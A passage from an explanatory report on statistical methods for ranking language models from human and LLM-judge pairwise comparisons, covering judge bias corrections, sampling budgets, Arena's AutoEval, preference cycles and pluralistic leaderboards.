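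Dorner and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the largest possible gain was below a factor of two for every model, though close to two for some. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the largest possible gain exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

### How many judge answers to buy for each human label

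Those limits assume that judge answers cost nothing. With n human labels and M judge answers, which include one for every pair that people label, the variance of the best estimate is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M.

If a human label costs c_h and a judge answer costs c_j, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to buy

M/n = √(ρ²c_h / ((1 − ρ²)c_j))

judge answers for each human label.

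For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.31. At the first section's prices of $1.75 for a human comparison and $0.0025 for an answer from a self-hosted model, the best ratio is about 18 model answers to each human comparison. This mix costs 27% less than human labels alone for the same precision, close to the 31% that a free judge would save.

If this judge cost $0.36 an answer, the estimated price for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best combination of model and human judgments would cost 17% more than using people alone. The judge has to cost less than about $0.16 an answer, or 9% of the human price, to save money. A more expensive judge could still save money if it agreed with people more often.

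### What comparisons alone cannot show

Prediction-powered inference corrects each model's score without identifying the cause of the error. The previous section described another approach, which adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model. The July 2026 revision of that work, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proves that comparisons alone can't remove length bias, even though the length term appears to do so without human labels.

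Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, a gap of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Three explanations fit this result equally well: the long answer is better by 1 and length doesn't affect the judgment, the two answers are equally good and the judge adds 1 for length, or the long answer is worse by 1 and the judge adds 2 for length.

Comparing more answers does not solve this problem. In the previous section's notation, the comparisons determine only the sum θ + cx, an answer's quality plus the judge's reward for its length. Adding some amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every predicted result unchanged. Headings, bullet points and any other fixed feature of an answer cause the same problem. Position bias can be separated from quality because the judge can see the same pair in both orders.

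Xu and colleagues checked this with real judges on sets of different sizes. The largest had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the likelihood was still exactly flat, so the extra data contained no information about c.

The model gives an answer anyway because its prior assumes that quality and length are unrelated. The Moon answers in the previous section satisfied this assumption by design. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

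### Two ways to separate quality from taste

One solution is to have the judge compare short and long versions of the same content. The quality terms cancel, leaving only the judge's length bias, c, and its position bias. If there is no position bias and the judge prefers the long version 80% of the time, c is ln 4, or about 241 Elo points.

Xu and colleagues call this *paired rendering*. With eight texts in two versions each, the comparisons provided 10.8 units of log-likelihood evidence about c, and with 40 texts they provided 172.7. When the model did not tie the two versions of each text together, the comparisons provided no such evidence in either case.

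The method relies on the extra words adding nothing of value. If the long version includes a helpful example, some of the judge's preference for it is justified, and the correction would remove that part too. Paired rendering is therefore better for correcting for padding and formatting than for differences in thoroughness.

The other solution is to collect some trusted comparisons, from people or a much stronger judge, and use the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. In 6,000 simulated decisions with ten or more trusted labels, this check never applied a harmful correction. The decisions came from only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%.

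The check often left the correction off when it would have helped. With 40 trusted labels, it turned the correction on in 59% of the cases where length was misleading. It raised the share of the true top five found to 76%, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. The 40 labels cost about 14 cents from a strong LLM judge but would cost $70 from people, at $1.75 each.

### Choosing pairs when the judge is biased

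Human labels go further if what they reveal about a judge's bias carries over to new pairs. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, build this into a reward model. Published in September, their method describes the two kinds of label with different formulas:

log-odds of a human choosing the first response = Xᵀθ
log-odds of the judge choosing it = Xᵀθ + Wᵀa.

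X contains the differences between the two responses that matter to people, weighted by θ. W contains features that predict where the judge differs from people, weighted by a. Human labels help estimate θ, and judge labels help estimate both θ and a.

Some judge labels are less useful than they appear. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in every pair, the judge's choices can't show which of the two it was rewarding. Pairs of equal length avoid the problem. The method, called NAOD, calculates the information about θ that remains after allowing for uncertainty about a:

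A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

A is the apparent information about people's preferences, D is the information about the judge's bias, and C measures how much they overlap. NAOD then selects the pairs that most reduce the errors in θ that would change a trained language model's behaviour.

The tester decides in advance how much to spend on people and how much on the judge, and NAOD chooses which pairs the judge will label.

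Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 LLM judges, using budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The main measure was *regret*, the loss from training on an imperfect reward. NAOD's average regret was 29.1% lower than without its bias adjustment and 18.9% lower than that of D-optimal design.

However, the true reward is unknown, so they measured regret against a reward model fitted to other human votes. On the more direct test of predicting new human votes, the gain nearly disappears:

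| Training labels | Human votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 56.84% |
| Human labels and random judge labels | 58.22% |
| Human labels and D-optimal judge labels | 58.19% |
| Human labels and NAOD judge labels | 58.27% |

Adding judge labels improved accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, and choosing them with NAOD instead of at random added 0.05.

The method also needed 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and judge labels to learn the features in X and W. The budgets exclude these pairs, which number nearly 17 times the largest human budget and would cost about $15,000 at $1.75 each. Arena already has such data, but a team starting from nothing would have to collect it. In a simulation with too little earlier data, errors in W made NAOD worse than the version that ignores bias when choosing pairs.

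### Arena's AutoEval

Arena uses its stock of human votes to score new models before the public has voted on them. Its AutoEval system relies on a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes, and it works in four steps:

1. Sample real prompts and responses from the live site.
2. Have the new model respond to the same prompts.
3. Score both responses to each prompt with the reward model, and convert the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one model and 0.3 for the other.
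4. Add these votes to the human votes on other models and calculate scores in the usual way.

This takes under an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored more than 40 models released later. The rank correlation between these scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when the true gap between them was more than 10 points, and always when it was more than 15. Human votes could not separate models within 5 points of each other, so they provided no reliable answer to check AutoEval against.

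Arena ran this test itself, using votes from its own site. The correlation could also be high despite many ordering errors. If AutoEval divided 40 models correctly into ten groups of four but reversed the order within every group, the rank correlation would still be 0.98. The accuracy by score gap is more informative. Most neighbouring models in the November 2026 top ten were fewer than 10 points apart, so AutoEval could identify the leading group but not reliably order it.

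Arena suggests using the system to shortlist models before a full human evaluation, and it is accurate enough for that. But none of the four steps uses human labels on the new model to correct its score. If the reward model overrates the new model's style, the score will be too high until people vote. Those first votes could correct the AutoEval score, by the method described at the start of this section, instead of just replacing it.

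### Leaving only the uncertain pairs to people

Another way to combine model and human judgments is to have a model make the easy comparisons. *EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025) does this for images using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description.

To sort faces by age, EZ-Sort first uses CLIP to divide the images through a series of two-way choices, for example between "rounded cheeks, large forehead" and "defined cheekbones, mature jawline". It combines the results into three to five broad groups and gives each image a starting Elo score. It then runs merge sort, filling in the result of a comparison if the scores make it sufficiently predictable and asking a person otherwise.

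| Face images | Human comparisons, earlier merge-sort method | Human comparisons, EZ-Sort | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 126 | 89 | 29% |
| 50 | 240 | 142 | 41% |
| 100 | 582 | 467 | 20% |

For 100 images, Park and colleagues also report a saving of 90.5% compared with asking about all 4,950 pairs, but merge sort alone accounts for most of that. (They state elsewhere that people settled only 31% of the comparisons for 100 images, which doesn't fit the 467 in their results.)

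Three experts who sorted 30 retinal images agreed with one another more closely when using EZ-Sort than when using the earlier method, with reliability scores of 0.94 and 0.89. For historical photographs, the score was lower with EZ-Sort, at 0.73 compared with 0.78. Agreement is a weak test of accuracy here, because when CLIP decides a comparison the same way for all three experts, their rankings become more alike even if CLIP is wrong.

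The same weakness would affect a version for text. People would see only the pairs the model is uncertain about, so nobody would catch its confident mistakes. Sending people a small random sample of the other pairs would show how often the model gets those wrong.

It is safer to use an LLM only to choose the prompts and have people make all the comparisons. In Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues' *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), an LLM predicts which prompts will produce a clear human preference between two models. The method keeps a running total of evidence for each model, starting at 1. At one setting, a vote for a model multiplies its total by 1.2 and a vote against multiplies it by 0.8. Voting stops when either total reaches 20, which keeps the chance of choosing the worse model to at most 5%. With ordinary prompts and a 60% win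 rate, this takes about 150 votes.

When the method shows some prompts more often than they occur in normal use, it scales down the evidence from them to match. The result therefore applies to the normal mix of prompts, unlike the results of the screening and maximum discrepancy methods described earlier. The 5% limit holds even if the LLM's predictions are poor, because bad predictions only make the test take longer.

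Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a sorting algorithm to choose which models to compare, and produced accurate rankings with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget. Part of that saving comes from sorting and stopping early, neither of which requires an LLM.

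## When people disagree or preferences run in circles

The corrections in the previous section treat people's verdicts as the truth that a cheap judge should match. But people also disagree with one another, and more votes do not always settle the matter. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B. Three quite different situations could produce that figure:

- *Slips.* Everyone would prefer A after careful reading, but each voter picks the wrong answer 40% of the time.
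- *Tastes.* 60% of people always prefer A, and the other 40% always prefer B.
- *Prompts.* Everyone prefers A on 60% of prompts, such as those about code, and B on the rest.

If each person votes once, on their own prompt, the votes look the same in all three cases, and 263 of them are enough to show that A wins more than half the time. More votes narrow the interval around 60%. If the split comes from slips, this brings the tester closer to a verdict that every voter would accept. If it comes from differing tastes, choosing A still disappoints 40% of people. If it comes from differences between prompts, the winner can change when people start asking for different things.

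Repeated questions can tell these cases apart. The table shows how often two votes would favour the same model.

| Cause of the 60% | Same person, same prompt, asked twice | Two people, same prompt | Same person, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Tastes | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Prompts | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Fifty repeats of each kind would easily distinguish 52% from 100%. But real votes mix all three causes, and a mistake that the same person makes every time looks like a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that people often answer questions they have no view on, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In their two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

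### Three groups and no winner

Disagreement can also leave a group with no consistent order. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a *Condorcet cycle*.

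Each model wins half its matches, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the interval for every gap is about ±18 Elo points, but a two-to-one majority in one pair, taken alone, would imply a gap of 120. The fit therefore shows a precise three-way tie even though every pair is lopsided. Uneven sampling would break the tie unless the platform reweighted the votes.

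Merge sort gives a definite order instead. If it starts with A and B, A wins. It then compares A with C, and C wins, which gives the order C, A, B. It never compares B with C, so it doesn't detect that most people prefer B to C. Starting with B and C gives the order A, B, C, and starting with C and A gives B, C, A. Repeating each comparison only increases confidence in whichever order the algorithm reached.

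Reward models have the same difficulty. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a single score per response can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* accepts that preferences are partly cyclic and keeps a Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. It corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model, which removes mistakes but could also remove minority tastes. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that can represent cycles and tests it on data containing artificial cycles, built by letting each response win on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

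### How often cycles occur

No published study seems to report how often human votes on language models form cycles. The closest evidence comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted held-out votes almost no better than those that do not, so strong cycles among the language models are unlikely to be common, though weak ones could still exist among near-ties. In an early Arena dataset, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, so no cycle could have affected first place.

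Showing that there is no cycle takes more votes than failing to find one. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) assumes that a cycle exists and rejects that assumption only if the votes are strong enough evidence against every possible cycle. For three models where the better one in each pair wins 60% of the votes, the test needs about 280 votes per pair, or 840 in total, to have a 90% chance of ruling out a cycle. Toyoda tried the test only on simulated votes.

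LLM judges are easier to study than people because researchers can ask them about every pair. A judge that flipped coins would produce cycles in 25% of trios. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent preferences on 21–23% of instructions with GPT-3.5-Turbo, hardly better than coin flips, and on 4.0–8.5% with GPT-4-Turbo. The GPT-4-Turbo rate was highest when all three models being compared were close in quality.

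More recent results vary with the task and how cycles are counted. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare summaries for coherence, and 0.8–4.1% of trios formed cycles. Each document had eight summaries, and therefore 56 trios, so between a third and a half of documents still had at least one cycle. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of trios for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It leaves out some trios in which no cycle is possible, which raises the percentages.

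Many of these cycles come from position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, on pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed which summary the judge preferred in 24–53% of pairs. Among trios of summaries where the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, at most 1.7% formed a cycle, but in the worst cases only 117 to 161 of 800 trios met this condition. Letting judges declare ties and having them assess each criterion separately first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%.

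Some cycles in a language model's preferences may arise the same way as the cycle among the three groups of voters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model can have several competing preference orders, each consistent in itself, and that mixing answers based on different orders produces the cycle.

Cycles on single prompts matter little when ranking whole models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and averaged the results over all instructions and both presentation orders. None of the 1,140 trios of models formed a cycle. Gupta and Kumar removed all cycles by reversing as few answers as possible, but the resulting rankings agreed with human rankings no more consistently than simple win rates did.

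The choice of baseline had a larger effect. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked the 20 models by win rate against a single baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline, though some of that movement is ordinary noise among close models. Comparing all 190 pairs instead of 19 raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a small gain for ten times as many comparisons. They also designed a tournament that performed almost as well as comparing all pairs, although it compares a new model with only about log₂ M of the M existing ones, or five out of 20.

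### Why similar models are easier to separate

Bakshi and colleagues did find a consistent error in the size of the gaps between Arena's scores. When two models are related, people prefer the stronger one more often than Bradley–Terry predicts. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, a gap of 105 Elo points, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, or 73 points.

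Across the whole dataset, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, relative to unrelated pairs. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller dataset from 2025 shows a similar pattern, but less clearly.

The likely reason is that two versions of a model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them by the few details that differ. Unrelated models differ in many ways, and voters weigh those differences by their own tastes. In Thurstone's terms, a voter's impressions of two related models are correlated, so the difference between them is less noisy.

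A company testing a new version against the old one therefore needs fewer direct votes than the leaderboard scores suggest. A factor of 1.37 reduces the number of decisive votes needed by almost half. The total number of votes falls by less, a factor of about 1.6, because versions of the same model tie more often than unrelated models (44% of votes, compared with 35%).

Adding four to six parameters to the Bradley–Terry model roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models but barely changed the leaderboard order.

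### Choosing what to rank by

Frauen and colleagues avoid assuming that one score per model explains every result. They first decide which quantity the ranking should report, and only then estimate it. The quantity is an average over prompts,

θ = average of F(μ(x)),

where μ(x) is the full table of win rates for prompt x and F is a rule that turns the table into scores. The choice of F can change the winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time:

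| Model | Average win rate | Rank centrality | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.39 | 55% |
| B | 67.5% | 0.35 | 45% |
| C | 27.5% | 0.25 | 10% |

*Rank centrality* scores each model by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend on it if they kept switching models, moving more often to those that beat the current one. B has the best average because it beats C by a wide margin, and a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of votes would also put B first. A comes first by the other two rules. Someone choosing among all three models for a single job may prefer A, since most people prefer it to either alternative. None of these rules can break the tie in the example with three groups of voters, because that example is symmetrical.

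The estimation has three steps:

1. Train a machine-learning model to predict the win rates for each prompt. It can use an LLM judge's verdict as one of its inputs.
2. Apply F to the predictions and average over all prompts.
3. Correct the average with the human votes. Each vote contributes its prediction error, divided by the chance that the pair was selected and multiplied by how strongly that pair's win rate affects the score.

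For example, if the model predicts that A will win 70% of the time and a voter chooses A, the error is 0.3. If the pair had a one-in-ten chance of selection, dividing by 0.1 turns that error into 3 before the last multiplication. The correction works like the one for biased judges in the previous section. To avoid biasing the prediction errors, the method never predicts a vote with a model trained on that vote.

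The same mathematics shows where to spend a budget. To minimise the sum of the scores' variances, the chance of asking about a pair on a given prompt should be proportional to

√(variance of the vote × sensitivity² / cost),

within a set minimum and a maximum of 1. If expert comparisons cost four times as much for one pair as for another, the tester should ask about the expensive pair half as often.

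The best pairs to compare also depend on F. For average win rates, the rule samples a pair that splits 50–50 about 1.7 times as often as one that splits 90–10. For Bradley–Terry scores estimated without assuming the model, it samples the 90–10 pair about 1.7 times as often as the 50–50 pair. Without the model, results from other pairs can't be used to estimate a lopsided pair's log-odds, and log-odds are hardest to estimate when one side nearly always wins. This is another reason that concentrating on close contests works only if the scoring model is right.

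Frauen and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated votes, where they knew the true scores. Intervals designed to contain the truth 95% of the time did so in 85–97% of runs, compared with 5–20% for the same predictions without the correction. The correction reduced estimation error by about half to two-thirds. But a version that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was more accurate when that model was exactly right.

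The budget rule helped much less than the correction. It lowered the error by 4–15% compared with random selection, depending on F, and the margins of error overlapped. On real Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 models, all three scoring rules gave rankings largely consistent with the original leaderboard.

### Leaderboards that represent minorities

An average over voters can hide a large minority, whichever F the tester chooses. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) gives an example with six models. In one population, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, tastes are more mixed, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The votes on each pair of models split the same way in both populations, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f in both.

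If people try the top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first population will see only the three models they like least. Collecting one vote per person cannot reveal this difference, however many people vote, because it appears only in how the same person's answers relate to each other.

Haghtalab and colleagues want rankings that satisfy *local stability*. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k and every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything in the top k. In the first population, the Bradley–Terry ranking fails at k = 3 because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c. Moving f up to second place solves the problem.

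Their algorithm builds a top k in rounds:

1. Find a lottery over small groups of models such that, for any single model, few users would prefer it to every member of a randomly drawn group.
2. Choose the group in the lottery that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied, and add it to the list. A user counts as satisfied if the best model in this group matches or beats the best model in a randomly drawn group at least about a quarter of the time.
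3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat with the others, choosing a smaller group each time.

After each round, at most about a quarter of the remaining users are still dissatisfied. Users only compare their favourites from small groups, so nobody has to rank every model. The number of questions per user grows roughly in proportion to k. To produce a full ranking, the algorithm joins lists of one, two, four, eight and more models.

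The proven guarantee is much weaker than local stability. It allows about 16/k of users to prefer an outside model for a single list, and about 64/k for a full ranking. For a top ten (k = 10), both limits exceed 100%, so the proof guarantees nothing, and the case for the method at that size depends on simulations.

For the main simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models from a public set of Arena votes and calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They simulated users whose rankings varied around these 20 rankings. The overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed at k = 4 and k = 5 when users stayed close to their category's ranking, failed at k = 5 when they varied more, and passed when they varied a great deal. Two versions of the new method passed in every case.

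Categories making up 30% of the simulated users ranked an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, while the overall ranking put it sixth. This one model explains why the ranking failed at four and five but not at three, since 30% is more than a quarter or a fifth but less than a third. The failure is milder than it sounds, because local stability counts every preference equally, however slight. The second choice of each of these categories was one of the top two models overall, the released Gemini 2.5 Pro or ChatGPT-4o.

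The simulation may also exaggerate how much people disagree. The smallest categories have about 2% of the votes, probably fewer than 3,000, so their rankings contain a lot of random error that the simulation counts as differences in taste. The simulated users never make mistakes, but with real voters the algorithm would have to repeat questions or accept some wrong answers about who is satisfied.

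In one run, the version with a guarantee used 39,080 simulated users and a median of 24 questions per user. The version without one, which adds one model at a time, used 74,150 users and a median of five questions. People in the early Arena data cast fewer than three votes each on average, so 24 questions would be a lot to ask of unpaid visitors. Bradley–Terry received votes on all 190 pairs from each of 100,000 simulated users, so it was not at a disadvantage for lack of votes.

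### What a single ranking saves

A single ranking is enough for the many people who want to know which model a typical person would prefer on a typical request. When models are sampled evenly, Bradley–Terry orders them by average win rate, so its ranking is suitable for this purpose even if its formula is wrong for individual pairs. The models it misorders tend to be close, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the average user.

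More detailed rankings need many more votes. The table gives estimates of the number of votes needed to compare 20 closely matched models, with a 95% interval of ±20 Elo points, or the equivalent in win rates, for each gap between models.

| What the tester wants to know | Votes |
|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry score per model | 22,000 |
| Average win rates, without a scoring model | 22,000 |
| Separate scores for ten kinds of prompt | 220,000 |
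| The win rate of each of the 190 pairs | 220,000 |
| The win rate of each pair on ten kinds of prompt | 2.2 million |

The second row requires no more comparisons than the first only if every pair is compared equally often. Rankings for different kinds of prompt also require fewer comparisons if the analysis shares information between similar prompts, as Frauen and colleagues' prediction step does.

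The pluralistic rankings don't fit in the table because they are designed for representation instead of precise scores. Multiplying the number of users by the median number of questions gives roughly 940,000 comparisons for one version and 370,000 for the other. At Arena's average of 8,700 votes a day, collecting them would take about 15 weeks for the first version and six for the second, and new models would arrive in that time.

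A tester whose budget covers only the first row can still record who cast each vote and what kind of prompt it was for. This takes no extra votes and can reveal a large split, such as one between coders and letter-writers, before anyone collects votes for separate rankings.
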